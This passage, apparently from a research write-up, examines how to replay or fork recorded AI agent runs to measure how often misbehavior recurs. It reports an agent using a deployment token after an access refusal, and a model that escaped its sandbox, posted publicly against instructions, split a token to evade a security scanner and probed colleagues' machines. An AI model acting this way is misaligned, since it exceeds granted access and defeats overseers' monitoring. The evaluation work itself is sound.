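| Tool name and number of earlier calls to it | Chawla and Koul | Each call gets its own response | Possibly the wrong response, with no warning |
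| Position in the run and content of the call | Luan and colleagues | Each call gets its own response | The replay stops |
| The call and all calls before it | Kumar and colleagues | Each call gets its own response | Misses |

Stricter keys produce fewer wrong responses but more misses. This is usually better for a forked agent, because researchers can count misses, while a wrong hit looks the same as a correct one. With more misses, the rule for handling them matters more.

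### What to do with a miss

The test libraries already had such rules. The *Usage* page for VCR.py, the Python version, lists four modes. The default, `once`, raises an error for a new request if a cassette already exists, and `none` raises one for any new request. `new_episodes` makes the real call for a new request and adds it to the cassette, while `all` makes every call for real. When a software test raises an error, a programmer repairs the test, but in an agent run the error can end the run or reach the agent as a tool response. These two outcomes affect the estimated rate quite differently.

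Ending the run is the safest choice for anyone who wants an exact replay. ActiveGraph's strict mode compares the new run with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. NovaFabric's mocked replay also stops by default when a call has no match or when the run ends with recorded responses left over. The rule about leftover responses would reject a forked run in which the agent reads the refusal, reports it to the user and finishes, which is about the best thing the agent could do. If researchers then calculate the rate from only the runs that were not stopped or rejected, they are selecting for runs that resemble the log.

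A miss can also return an error to the agent, which then carries on. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to benchmark 24 models on recorded tool servers. Agents may make the recorded calls in any sensible order, but a route the recorded run never took produces errors, and the benchmark scores it as a failure. Kamiński and colleagues accept this so that every model faces the same environment. Their software can call the live servers instead, but a model's score would then depend on the day of the test.

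Such errors can raise or lower the estimated recurrence rate, depending on the behavior. If the agent's wiki search for the interface's owner returns an error, the agent has lost an honest way to solve its problem and may go back to the deployment folder, where the token is, which would raise the rate. Errors lower the rate for a behavior that needs an unlogged call to succeed, such as sending customer data to an outside address. The rate could fall to zero if the researchers count only completed transfers, but counting attempts avoids this undercount. Repeated errors from tools that should work may also make the agent suspect a test.

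Another rule returns the nearest match. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of agents that plan trips for groups, had many misses because agents wrote arguments such as city names slightly differently. On a miss, its software retrieves the eight most similar recorded calls, and a language model writes a response in the same format. The software saves these responses in a separate file, so the main cassette contains only real ones and the experimenters can later repeat the missed calls on the real service. This works well for two spellings of one city. When a call differs in substance, the nearest match draws the agent back toward the logged path. If the agent in a continuation looks in the deployment folder for a contact list, it might receive the logged directory listing, which includes the token file. The estimated rate would then rise because the agent had been shown the tempting file again.

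Finally, the software can pass the call to another source, such as a restored machine, the live service or a language model. ActiveGraph's permissive mode makes a fresh call when nothing matches. NovaFabric sorts unmatched calls by how much they could change, from reads to external side effects, and runs a call live only if the operator has allowed its category. Passing calls on avoids lost runs and artificial errors, but it introduces the other source's biases. That source may also lack objects the agent appeared to write earlier, because, as Luan and colleagues point out, replaying a write's success message does not recreate the written object. If the agent saved its notes at step 10 and the cassette played back "saved", a live read at step 26 finds no such file. The agent may then conclude that someone deleted its work, which it would have had no reason to think in the original situation.

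### How dropped runs change the rate

Suppose researchers draw 200 continuations and end each one at its first miss. In 80 of them, every call hits, and 24 of these 80 show the behavior. The other 56 stop early or report the problem without making an unlogged call. The simple estimate is $24/80 = 30\%$, with a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 41%.

The true rate also depends on the 120 continuations that left the log. If $r$ is the share of them that would have shown the behavior with correct responses, the rate among all 200 is

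$$\frac{24 + 120\,r}{200} = 0.12 + 0.6\,r.$$

Since $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the data are consistent with any rate from 12% to 72%, and running more continuations would not narrow that range. The estimate of 30% is right only if $r$ is also 30%. If 5% of the dropped runs would have shown the behavior, the rate is 15%, which is half the simple estimate and well outside its interval.

$r$ is probably low here because the cassette comes from a run that ended with the behavior, so it contains all the calls leading to that behavior but lacks most of the alternatives. For example, an agent that asks a colleague for access leaves the log at once. If researchers had forked a run in which the agent behaved well, the agent would mostly behave well in the continuations that stayed on the log, and dropping the rest would make it look safer than it is.

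Several other studies also excluded some kinds of runs more than others. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld and accepted a run only if its printed output, database changes and test results all matched. With the original random-number settings, 42 runs passed. All 41 runs with at most one login passed, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. Of the 24 runs with twenty or more interactions, 4 passed, and of the 20 that used several apps, none did. These traits overlap, so the figures don't show which of them matters, but a study of the accepted runs would include few long runs and none that used several apps. Most rejections came from trivial differences. In 25 runs the first mismatch was the printed expiry time of a login token, and when Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, 24 reached the same checked end state as the original.

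Ignoring such text would have kept those runs from failing, because their code did not change. Liu and Lu warn that ignoring it may not be safe with a live agent, which can react to a changed expiry time.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applied a similar test to software-repair runs before forking them. Of 111 runs, 80 replayed exactly. Mismatches were typically caused by commands that printed random tokens or listed items in an unpredictable order, and half of the first mismatches came after step 26. The experimenters dropped the failed runs because continuing from a different state "would measure a different history", and drew replacements from the same categories in a fixed order. This keeps the balance between categories but can't restore the kinds of runs that fail to replay within each one. In one category, only 73% of runs replayed exactly.

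Some projects also select recordings by outcome. *Weblica* kept a recorded website for training only if an agent could complete its task there with the network cut off. This filter makes sense for training because an unsolvable task is useless there. If researchers used the same filter when estimating how often agents succeed or fail, it would largely determine the estimate.

### Hits with an outdated response

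A false hit occurs when a call matches an entry but the real tool would have responded differently, usually because the agent has changed something in the meantime. The stale refusal after a granted access request is one example. Whether it can occur depends on the rule for misses, because the access request is itself an unlogged call:

- If a miss ends the run, the continuation stops at the access request and never reaches the stale refusal.
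- If a miss returns an error, the agent learns that its request failed. The later refusal is then consistent with what the agent knows, though not with what the company would have done.
- If a language model or a similar recorded call supplies a message that access has been granted, the agent next receives a refusal that contradicts it.

Returning an error for every call missing from the recording keeps a cassette consistent, but it means that nothing new the agent tries will work. A sophisticated response to one missing call can do more damage than a crude one if later calls are still answered from the recording.

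False hits can still occur when runs end at the first miss. Suppose the logged agent restarted the notification service after the fork and then checked its status. If a continuation skips the restart and only checks the status, its call is in the cassette, and it is wrongly told that the service restarted two seconds ago. All its calls hit, so it counts among the 80 runs that stayed on the log. The range from 12% to 72% assumes that all those hits were correct. If 8 of the 24 sightings occurred only because of an outdated response, the lower end falls to 8%.

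The history matching that Kumar and colleagues use avoids such errors. Developers can label the tools that never change anything, and the software then ignores calls to those tools so that harmless reads don't prevent later matches. The method therefore depends on the labels being correct. Clocks, other users and background jobs can also change a response without any call from the agent, and a record of the agent's calls can't account for those changes.

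False hits also make the hit rate a poor measure of quality. Loosening the key raises the hit rate, but the extra hits are the most likely to be wrong.

### Misses in Firefly's simulator

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed account of how often a large cassette can answer an agent in *Firefly*. They had a language model explore 240 real tool servers, recorded every call, and turned the results into 5,144 tasks with known answers. A simulator then replaced the servers. If an agent's call is identical to a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded response. Otherwise it retrieves the most similar recorded calls, and a language model chooses how to respond. If the calls mean the same thing, for example if only a plural differs, the model returns the recorded response unchanged. If the difference is minor, such as a request for another file format, it writes a new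 response. If the meaning differs, it rejects the call with an error.

Over 124,765 calls by a small model at various stages of training, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call, recorded response returned | 33.1% |
| Equivalent call, recorded response returned | 18.4% |
| New response written by a language model | 13.8% |
| Call rejected with an error | 34.7% |

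Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs, but this percentage excludes rejected calls. Of all calls, 51.5% received a real recorded output and about a third received an error.

These conditions favor a cassette. The recordings come from thousands of explorations instead of one log. Lu and colleagues also kept only servers without logins or memory of earlier calls, which excludes most false hits caused by the agent's own actions. A single log of an agent working inside a company would cover far less.

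They also had a language model compare the agent's calls with the recorded calls and grouped the results by whether the agent solved the task. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls matched exactly, 10.4% deviated slightly and 13.8% deviated in a major way. In failed runs, 66.8% deviated in a major way, almost five times the share in successful runs, which suggests that misses are related to the outcome. Dropping every run with a major deviation would therefore remove mostly failures and raise the measured success rate without any change in the agent. The figures count calls, not runs, so they don't show how much the rate would rise.

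Lu and colleagues find the pattern reassuring. They think it suggests that the errors fall mainly on calls that are wrong anyway, such as calls about the wrong company, and that the simulator does not leak answers to agents that depart from the recording. They add that some successful runs included major deviations. Mistaken calls probably explain much of the pattern, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will make calls that no recording of a correct solution contains.

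The simulator's errors may also cause some of the failures. An agent that chooses a valid but unrecorded route receives an error where the real server would have given it the information it needed. It may then run out of attempts or make calls that deviate even further, so the run fails with a high share of deviations. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can reject valid routes. They note that deviations and failures also go together in the untrained model, so the errors do not selectively shape the trained one. But the untrained model used the same simulator, so this comparison can't show whether the errors caused some of its failures.

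To separate the two explanations, researchers could take calls that the cassette answers correctly, replace a random tenth of the responses with the simulator's usual error, and compare the outcomes with those of untouched runs. Because the failed calls are chosen at random, any drop in success must come from the errors. The same experiment works for a forked agent if researchers measure the recurrence rate instead of the success rate. If random errors make the agent in the notification case take the token more often, then the cassette causes some of the sightings in any run with misses.

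## Restored containers, filesystems and virtual machines

A restored copy of the agent's machine can compute new tool responses, while a cassette can only repeat recorded ones. If a continuation searches the code for a word that the original agent never looked for, the copy runs the search on the original files and returns the correct result. Researchers make these copies from a snapshot, which is a saved state of a filesystem, container or virtual machine that they can restore and run from that point. How well this works depends on what the snapshot includes, and no snapshot includes anything outside the machine.

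### What each kind of snapshot saves

The simplest snapshot of a coding task is a commit, the unit in which the version-control program Git stores a project's history. A commit contains only files that someone has added to the project, so it lacks files the agent created but never added, and software installed elsewhere on the disk. It also lacks files that the project's settings tell Git to ignore, which is where programmers usually keep passwords and tokens. In the notification case, a machine restored from a commit would therefore probably have no token file, and the estimated recurrence rate would be zero.

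Docker, a widely used program for running containers, builds a container's disk from layers. It can take a snapshot of the filesystem by saving the container's changes as a new layer. The snapshot leaves out running programs and any folders the container shares with its host machine. If the agent started a test server at step 12, the restored container has the server's code, but the server isn't running, so the agent can't connect to it.

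Restoring only the files is sometimes enough to rebuild an agent's container. *TenonAgent* (2026), which describes software that shuts down agents' containers to save memory and rebuilds them later, gives the conditions. Each action must run as a fresh process and end completely before the shutdown. Later actions can't depend on a background program, an open connection, a live shell or an interpreter's memory from earlier ones. All lasting changes must be in designated folders. If a run doesn't meet these conditions, the software keeps its container running.

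To save running programs as well, researchers can use CRIU, a Linux tool that writes the memory and open files of a group of processes to disk. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* lists programs the tool cannot save, including those that use a hardware device, those running under a debugger and graphical programs connected to a real display. Locked files and connections to anything outside the group require special options. If an agent is in the middle of a debugging session at the step where researchers want to fork, they may therefore have no usable snapshot of its processes.

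CRIU does not copy the filesystem, so researchers need a separate snapshot of it from the same moment. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), restoring only the files can leave a running program holding the contents of files that no longer exist, and a program restored without its files works on files that have changed since the snapshot.

A virtual machine snapshot covers the operating system and everything running on it. Firecracker, the software behind several of Amazon's cloud services, saves the machine's memory and the state of its emulated hardware. Brooker (2022) also includes the processor's registers. The disk again needs its own copy, although some hosted services include one. For one such service, AWS's *Working with snapshots* lists running processes, the disk and open network connections as part of the snapshot.

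Dong and colleagues compare what each method saves and how long it takes. E2B is a service that runs agents' code in virtual machines, and DeltaBox is their own system, which saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot.

| Method | Files | Running programs | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Git working copy | Yes | No | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Copy of the folder | Yes | No | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
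| Docker layer and restart | Yes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Disk snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Yes | No | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | Separate copy | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

These differences matter to software that saves and restores at nearly every step, the use Dong and colleagues had in mind. To estimate a recurrence rate, researchers save once and restore perhaps a hundred times, which takes about 42 seconds with E2B. Even the slowest method Dong and colleagues measured, copying the files back and repeating every earlier action, took 14.2 seconds per restore, or about 24 minutes for a hundred. The model usually needs much longer than that to produce a hundred continuations, so completeness matters more than speed when choosing a method.

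Storage can be a bigger problem, because nobody knows during a run which step will be interesting later. A full memory snapshot of a virtual machine with 4 GiB of memory takes about 4 GiB, so saving one before each of 50 steps takes about 200 GiB. In Dong and colleagues' coding tasks, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files. If each step changed the same share of a virtual machine's memory, saving one full snapshot and then only the changes would reduce the total to about 28 GiB.

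### What no snapshot holds

CRIU's *External resources* calls anything "external" if part of its state lies outside the saved container. For an agent working in a company, this includes remote databases, the wiki, colleagues who might answer a message and other agents running elsewhere. It also includes credentials. In the notification case, the token is stored in a file, so any full filesystem snapshot contains it, but whether it still works depends on a record in the notification service. If someone has replaced the token since the day of the log, the restored agent reads the old token from the file and the service rejects it.

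Restoring a virtual machine can also break open network connections. The snapshot contains only one end of each connection, and the server at the other end may have closed its side weeks ago. Firecracker does not guarantee that connections survive, and AWS advises that programs check them and reopen them if necessary. If an agent's first command after the fork returns a connection error, the agent is already in a situation that did not occur in the log.

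Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, try to make changes to remote services reversible, as changes to local files are. In their example, an agent corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the corrections in place. Their software passes the agent's remote requests through an intermediary, which saves the old values before a request changes a database row. To return to an earlier point, the intermediary undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects any request it has no way to undo.

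This works for one run that goes back and tries again. Several continuations at once would overwrite one another's changes, so Guo and colleagues cut each forked container off from a remote service unless the service can create separate branches of its data, as a few databases can. Researchers could instead run the continuations one after another and undo the remote changes in between. The method assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see, because it can't undo other people's edits, such as a month of work by the rest of the company. It also needs to be in place during the original run, where rejecting a request such as sending an email would change what the agent does.

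Some software deliberately avoids restoring old permissions. When *Agent libOS* (2026) forks a saved agent, it rechecks the agent's permissions and removes any that have expired or been revoked. This is sensible, because restoring a snapshot could otherwise bring back lost access. However, continuations run to estimate a recurrence rate may then have fewer permissions than the original agent had, and may encounter refusals that it did not.

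### Clocks and random numbers

A container takes the time from its host, so one restored a month later combines today's date with log files that end a month earlier. A virtual machine has its own clock, which may continue from the moment of the save or jump to the present, depending on the software and its settings. With today's date, the agent in the notification case might conclude that customers have had no duplicate notifications for a month and report the problem as solved. With the old date, secure connections to outside services can fail because a certificate issued last week appears not yet valid. If the copy has no outside connections, the old date is the better choice.

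A less visible problem is that clones can produce identical random numbers. Many programs generate these numbers by applying a fixed formula to a number in memory called the seed. A memory snapshot contains the seed, so every clone made from it continues with the same sequence. Brooker considers uniqueness perhaps the biggest challenge with clones. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) gives identifiers, secrets and nonces (numbers that a program must use only once) as examples of values that clones have to generate separately. Two clones that write to shared storage under the same supposedly unique name would overwrite each other's files. AWS recommends generating such values after the restore and getting random numbers from the operating system, whose source stays different in each clone.

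Shared seeds can also distort the measured rate. Suppose a program on the machine times out at random in 10% of runs, and the agent shows the behavior in 60% of continuations after a timeout and in 5% otherwise. The rate across all runs is 10.5%. If every clone has the same seed, the timeout happens in all of them or in none, and the researchers measure either 60% or 5% with a narrow confidence interval. That may be what they want if they have defined the environment as one in which the program behaves exactly as it did in the recorded run. To average over the possible outcomes, they need a new seed for each clone. A model that runs inside the saved machine needs a new seed for each clone in either case, because otherwise all its continuations could be identical.

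### A fork from pause to discard

Guo and colleagues' software saves both files and running programs, which makes it a good illustration of the whole procedure. Adapted to the notification case, a fork at step 22 would go as follows:

1. **Pause.** After step 21, the software waits for all commands and remote calls to finish, blocks new ones and freezes every process in the container.
2. **Save.** CRIU writes the processes' memory to disk. The filesystem takes a snapshot, which is nearly instant because it copies data only when something later changes it. The software notes the agent's position in its sequence of remote calls, unfreezes the processes and accepts the snapshot only if every part succeeded.
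3. **Clone.** For each continuation, the software creates a separate container with its own files and processes. Researchers set the clock and replace the seeds.
4. **Run.** They load the logged messages through step 21, and the model draws a new action. Its commands run for real inside the clone, with real effects on the clone's files.
5. **Discard.** They copy the new trajectory out and delete the clone, so nothing from one continuation can affect the next.

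Freezing matters because a program that keeps running can delete files or change connections while the software is still saving its state. The CRIU manual calls it dangerous to let processes continue after a save, and says that anyone who does so should at least take a filesystem snapshot at the same moment. Firecracker's *network for clones* documentation explains that cloned virtual machines all resume with the same network address, so each needs an isolated network.

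Guo and colleagues designed their software for a different purpose, helping agents recover from mistakes. An agent that returns to an earlier point therefore keeps its memory of the failed attempt and receives a description of how earlier attempts ended. A continuation has to start without either to match the situation in the log. In system and database administration tasks, the software added between 1% and 3% to the time an agent needed, an increase small enough to leave the software on during ordinary work.

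### Rebuilding a machine from its log

Researchers often find notable behavior in runs for which nobody saved a snapshot, and then have to rebuild the machine from the log. Gonuguntla reruns the logged commands in a fresh container, which requires the original starting files. This can also do harm outside the container, since rerunning a command that sent an email sends the email again.

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur et al., 2026) shows how accurate rebuilding can be under favorable conditions. Its agents answered multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator that always produces the same report from the same input. The researchers reran all 11,007 simulations from their logs. Of the 5,009 final reports they compared with the stored versions, 4,971 were identical and the other 38 differed only in line order.

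They then forked GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions, each just before the model received the report from its first successful simulation. To rebuild each workspace, they repeated all earlier file writes and simulations in order, including the failed ones. The log contained 115 of the reports in full, and all of them matched the rebuilt versions once they ignored file paths, timing lines and separators. For the other 16, the log held only the beginning and end of a very long report, so they could not compare the whole text.

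Each fork was continued six times, for 786 continuations in total. In half of them the model received the report as text, and in the other half it received an index of the report's sections and could open any of them. The files were identical in both cases. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 71.2% of the time with the text and 61.8% with the index, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The gap was about as large on the 115 shorter reports. In full runs that delivered the report as an index, the model often did not open the report and instead read a file of its own with more decimal places, then cut off digits instead of rounding.

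Even with an exact copy of the machine, therefore, the software that passes tool responses to the model has to shorten, index or format them as it did in the original run. An update to that software between the log and the replay could change a recurrence rate by as much as a real change in the environment.

Zhang and colleagues also limited the continuations to actions the rebuilt workspace could support. The model could read files and submit an answer, but it could not run another simulation. Two groups under the same restriction can still be compared fairly. The 71.2% is harder to interpret as a success rate, because a model that noticed a mistake in its simulation could not correct it.

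### Trace2Eval

Logs of ordinary work are much harder to rebuild from, because they show only the files and programs that the agent happened to look at. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, turned such logs into a coding benchmark. They collected about 20,000 anonymized sessions from real users and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct the starting point of selected ones:

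1. One agent extracts every file whose contents appear in the log. If the original agent changed a file, the reconstruction uses the earlier version, and it leaves out files that the original agent created.
2. A second agent fills the gaps. If the log shows half of a file, this agent writes the other half to fit the rest of the project and leaves the visible half unchanged. A third downloads public datasets and similar material.
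3. Another agent works out which software the user had installed. It keeps two containers, one for the start of the session and one for the current step. A package that the original agent used before installing anything belongs in the starting container. A package that it installed halfway through belongs only in the current one, from that step on.
4. The software replays the logged calls in order. A language model compares each result with the recorded one and scores the match from 0 to 1, and the average is the replay score. Low-scoring calls show where something is wrong. The agents repair it and try again, typically up to three times, before a person checks the result.

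In a trial on 100 sessions, 57 needed files from the user's computer. Reviewers could assess 46 of the reconstructed workspaces and accepted 38 of those (82.6%). In a separate trial, Shi and colleagues tried to rebuild 143 environments and were able to rebuild and score 132. The average replay score was 0.9175, and 119 of the 132 scored at least 0.8. They acknowledge that some finished tasks still lack essential files even after human review.

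The repair step clearly helps on average, raising the mean score from 0.8192 to 0.9175 where Shi and colleagues had scores from before and after it. In a smaller comparison, the hardest environments improved from 0.53 to 0.82, while the easiest fell from 0.99 to 0.93. They infer that repair mainly benefits environments with remaining faults and can damage good ones. But part of both changes may be chance, because they had sorted the environments by their scores without the full repair process. Some of the low scores were probably too low by chance, and some of the high ones too high.

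The replay score has two weaknesses for a forked agent. It is an average, so one wrong response lowers it by at most 0.02 in a run of fifty calls, however important that response is. It also covers only the calls in the log, but continuations soon make others. Suppose the log of the notification case shows the names of all the files in the deployment folder but the contents of only one. If the agent opens the folder's instructions in a continuation, it will read text invented by a language model. The real instructions might have contained the name of someone to ask for access, or a rule that nobody may use the token for other purposes, and even a perfect replay score would give no evidence of whether they did.

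### OpenAI's reruns of its own incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a practical use of rebuilt environments. During limited internal use, a model designed to work for long periods evaded several restrictions. On one task, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted its results to a public GitHub repository, although its instructions allowed posting only to Slack. On another, it split an access token into pieces so that a security scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews whole trajectories. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of environments where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity.

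OpenAI cautions that the model may not repeat the same misaligned action in every rerun, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. Good behavior in a rebuilt environment may therefore be due to chance or to a missing opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI does not report how often the original actions recurred. Running the same environments without the new safeguards would show how often they do.

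One of the missed actions suggests that a reconstruction can also cause misbehavior. The model noticed that a previously live resource was missing. It then began connecting to other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI does not say why the resource was missing. If it disappeared between the original run and the rerun, the model was reacting to a fault that was absent from the original situation.

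### How restored machines bias the rate

A complete snapshot gives nearly exact responses to commands that stay inside the machine, including commands that aren't in the log. It also reflects the agent's own changes, so it avoids a cassette's outdated responses. Most of the bias comes from calls that leave the machine. In a copy without outside connections, these calls fail in ways that the original agent never experienced, unless researchers send them to the real services or have a language model write the responses.

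In the notification case, the snapshot restores the code, the deployment folder and the token, but not the service that the token gives access to. Suppose that in the real company, 27 of 100 continuations would go straight to the deployment folder and use the token. Another 30 would first ask the owner of the interface for access, and 3 of those would later use the token, making the real rate 30%. In the restored machine, every attempt to reach the owner fails. If 12 of the 30 continuations that try to ask the owner then look in the folder and use the token, the estimate rises to 39%.

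The error can also go the other way. An agent that repeats its refused request now gets a connection error, where the real interface would have refused it again. The agent may decide that the service is down and stop. As with a cassette, counting attempts instead of successes keeps the rate from falling to zero. The researchers can then label the continuation as soon as the model writes the request with the token in it, without needing a response.

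A further bias arises when researchers study many logs and keep only those whose machines they can restore. Shi and colleagues excluded tasks that needed missing private files, services with a login, remote systems or a company's internal platforms, which would have ruled out the notification case. Their initial 300 sessions closely matched the overall mix of coding requests, but they measured that match before the exclusions helped reduce the set to 129. Excluding such tasks is reasonable for a benchmark, where every task has to run.

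Exclusions like these are a particular problem for behaviors that involve access, since an agent has more reason to misuse a credential when its work depends on a service that requires one. Suppose researchers collect 50 logs in which an agent encounters a refusal. In 35 of them, everything happens on one machine, and the agent works around the refusal in 4% of continuations. The other 15 involve remote services, and the rate is 20%. The average across all 50 is 8.8%, but researchers who can restore only the 35 local ones would report 4%, less than half the true rate, even if every snapshot were perfect.

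## Calls executed again on live services and the open web

When a call leaves a restored machine, the service that answered the original agent can answer it again. In live re-execution, the software sends each new call to the real service as it is today and returns the result to the agent. This method has no misses. If a continuation searches the company's wiki, it gets real wiki pages, and if it files an access request, the company's real system approves or denies it. When the system grants the request, it updates its own records, so the agent's next call also succeeds. A cassette can't update those records, and neither can a restored machine if they are stored elsewhere.

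The drawback is that the responses come from a different day than the log. The calls also have real consequences, since any email sent in a continuation goes to a real person.

### What changes after the day of the log

Suppose researchers fork the notification run six weeks later. By then, the person responsible for the interface has left the company, and her account is closed. The company has also upgraded the notification service, so each refusal now names the team to ask for access. The closed account removes an honest way to get the list, which probably makes the agent take the token more often. The new refusal message adds an honest way to get it, which probably has the opposite effect. The final count doesn't show how much each change contributed.

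Kamiński and colleagues measured how much real tool servers change. They took 246 recorded trajectories, sent the same calls to the live servers with no model involved, and compared each response with the recording. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned an identical response and 67% succeeded but returned a different one. Only 0.4% failed for a reason they could attribute to the server, such as a changed interface. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those were permanent faults, 26% of calls would be broken.

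| Type of server | Completed calls | Identical responses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
| Reference works | 48 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

Developer tools changed least because their content comes in numbered versions that people rarely rewrite. Law servers supplied almost half of the calls, and some reproduced every recorded response while others reproduced almost none, so the overall figure would differ with another mix of servers. A changed response need not change what an agent does, so the share of calls with a change that matters is probably well below 67%. But if researchers replay coding and legal research logs live and find more misbehavior in one group, part of the gap may come from differences in how much the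 services have changed.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured how scores change when grading is delayed by a few weeks. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and checks an agent's claims against the live pages it cited. When they regraded the same finished work, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because some pages no longer supported the claims. When they ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and graded each run promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline.

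Drift can affect a continuation even though fresh runs do about as well on today's pages as on last month's. A fresh run reads pages from a single date, while a continuation inherits notes from the day of the log and then reads today's pages. If the agent noted a price of $72 at step 10 and the shop now charges $81, the continuation has to explain a discrepancy that neither the original agent nor a fresh one encountered. An average over 77 tasks can also stay level while individual tasks move in opposite directions, so a stable average doesn't rule out a change in a recurrence rate, which concerns a single situation.

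Over longer periods, some tasks become impossible. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within one year. *WebFovea* (2026) describes tests of a browsing agent on 100 public tasks. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the experimenters' network. These figures understate the drift that can affect a recurrence rate, because a task can remain possible even if every page it uses has changed.

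Researchers who discard outdated cases also need a neutral rule for doing so. WebVoyager is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) followed the agent developer Browser Use in excluding 55 of these tasks as outdated and impossible to repair by changing dates. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), many of the 55 were difficult but possible. Another developer had made tasks easier, for example by accepting a recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original task required five. Such changes raise the measured success rate even if the agent has not improved. A researcher who drops forks as "outdated" after seeing how the continuations behaved could similarly shift a recurrence rate.

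The maintainers of *PersonaTrail* (2026) check for drift by replaying recorded browsing steps on the live site without a model. They keep a task if at least three replays reach the recorded final page. Otherwise, a language model given the answer tests whether the task is still possible. Before forking a run, researchers can similarly send the log's harmless read requests to the live service and compare the responses with the recorded ones. Close agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only calls the original agent made. For web searches, which vary by time, location and provider, *VistaHop* (2026) recommends recording the provider, the time, the query and the ranked results. Researchers can later use these records to identify continuations that received a different list.

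### A hundred continuations and one rate limit

Many services limit how many requests one user may send per minute. Suppose the limit is 60 and an agent sends two requests a minute. The original run stayed well under the limit, but a hundred parallel continuations send 200 requests a minute, and the service refuses about 70% of them. The researchers are then measuring how the agent behaves when most of its calls fail. The continuations are also no longer independent, because they share the same limit and each request leaves fewer for the others.

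Kamiński and colleagues lost nine of ten Wikipedia trajectories this way in an early test. They solved the problem by letting only one process contact each server at a time. In the example above, 30 continuations at once would just fit under the limit, so the hundred could run in four batches. That takes longer, but usually not long enough for drift to be a serious concern.

### Traces of the original run

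Drift would occur even if the original agent had never run, but the messages, files, accounts and posts that the agent left behind add a separate bias. A continuation may find these traces, which did not exist at the fork point. They are especially likely to affect the estimate because researchers fork a run for something notable the agent did, and the traces often show it. In the notification case, the service's access log now contains a successful request with the token. A continuation that reads the log might conclude that using the token is normal practice.

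What an agent posts on the open web can spread into other participants' work, as happened with PowerCool. OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, when it got around its sandbox and posted its results on GitHub. It had developed PowerCool, a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, and published it in a pull request, a public proposal to change the contest's code. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record submissions cite it. One of these came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. According to OpenAI, Opus read the request, built on it and credited it.

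Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much its two agents, Opus and OpenAI's Codex, relied on other people's work. Both could read current pull requests during their two weeks of runs, and Opus reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents did not reliably check for new pull requests during a run, and Opus learned of one important method mostly because Prime Intellect had to restart it. A fork is also a restart, so a continuation may reread a public page that the original agent had read only once.

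Suppose OpenAI restarted its model from just before it opened the pull request, with GitHub live. In a continuation, the model could find the closed request. It might see no reason to post a result that was already public, which would lower the estimated rate. Or it might take the request as evidence that posting was allowed, which would raise the rate. Deleting the request before the experiment would not restore the original situation, because the submissions that cite it would remain.

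In a follow-up, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 18 models in 153 runs with no internet access, partly because the earlier agents may have focused too much on existing pull requests. Each agent had the contest's code, the data and a connection to its own model. Cutting off internet access removes both drift and traces. It works for a contest that takes place entirely on one machine, but it would not work for the notification case, where the behavior is a request to another service.

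Published accounts of an incident can be traces too. Companies that investigate an agent's misbehavior often publish a report, so a continuation that searches for the same error message may find an analysis of its own earlier run. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which agents search the web during a test, find the test question with its answer, and copy the answer.

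Continuations can also leave traces for one another. Suppose an agent shows a behavior in 5% of continuations when it finds no earlier example and in 40% when it can find one. The researchers remove every trace of the original run and then run 100 continuations one after another on the live service. If each occurrence leaves an example for all later continuations, the expected number of occurrences is

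$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left[0.05\cdot 0.95^{\,i-1}+0.40\left(1-0.95^{\,i-1}\right)\right]\approx 33.$$

The estimate would be about 33%, although the rate in the original situation is 5%. Adding more continuations would move it closer to 40%.

### Side effects and ways to block them

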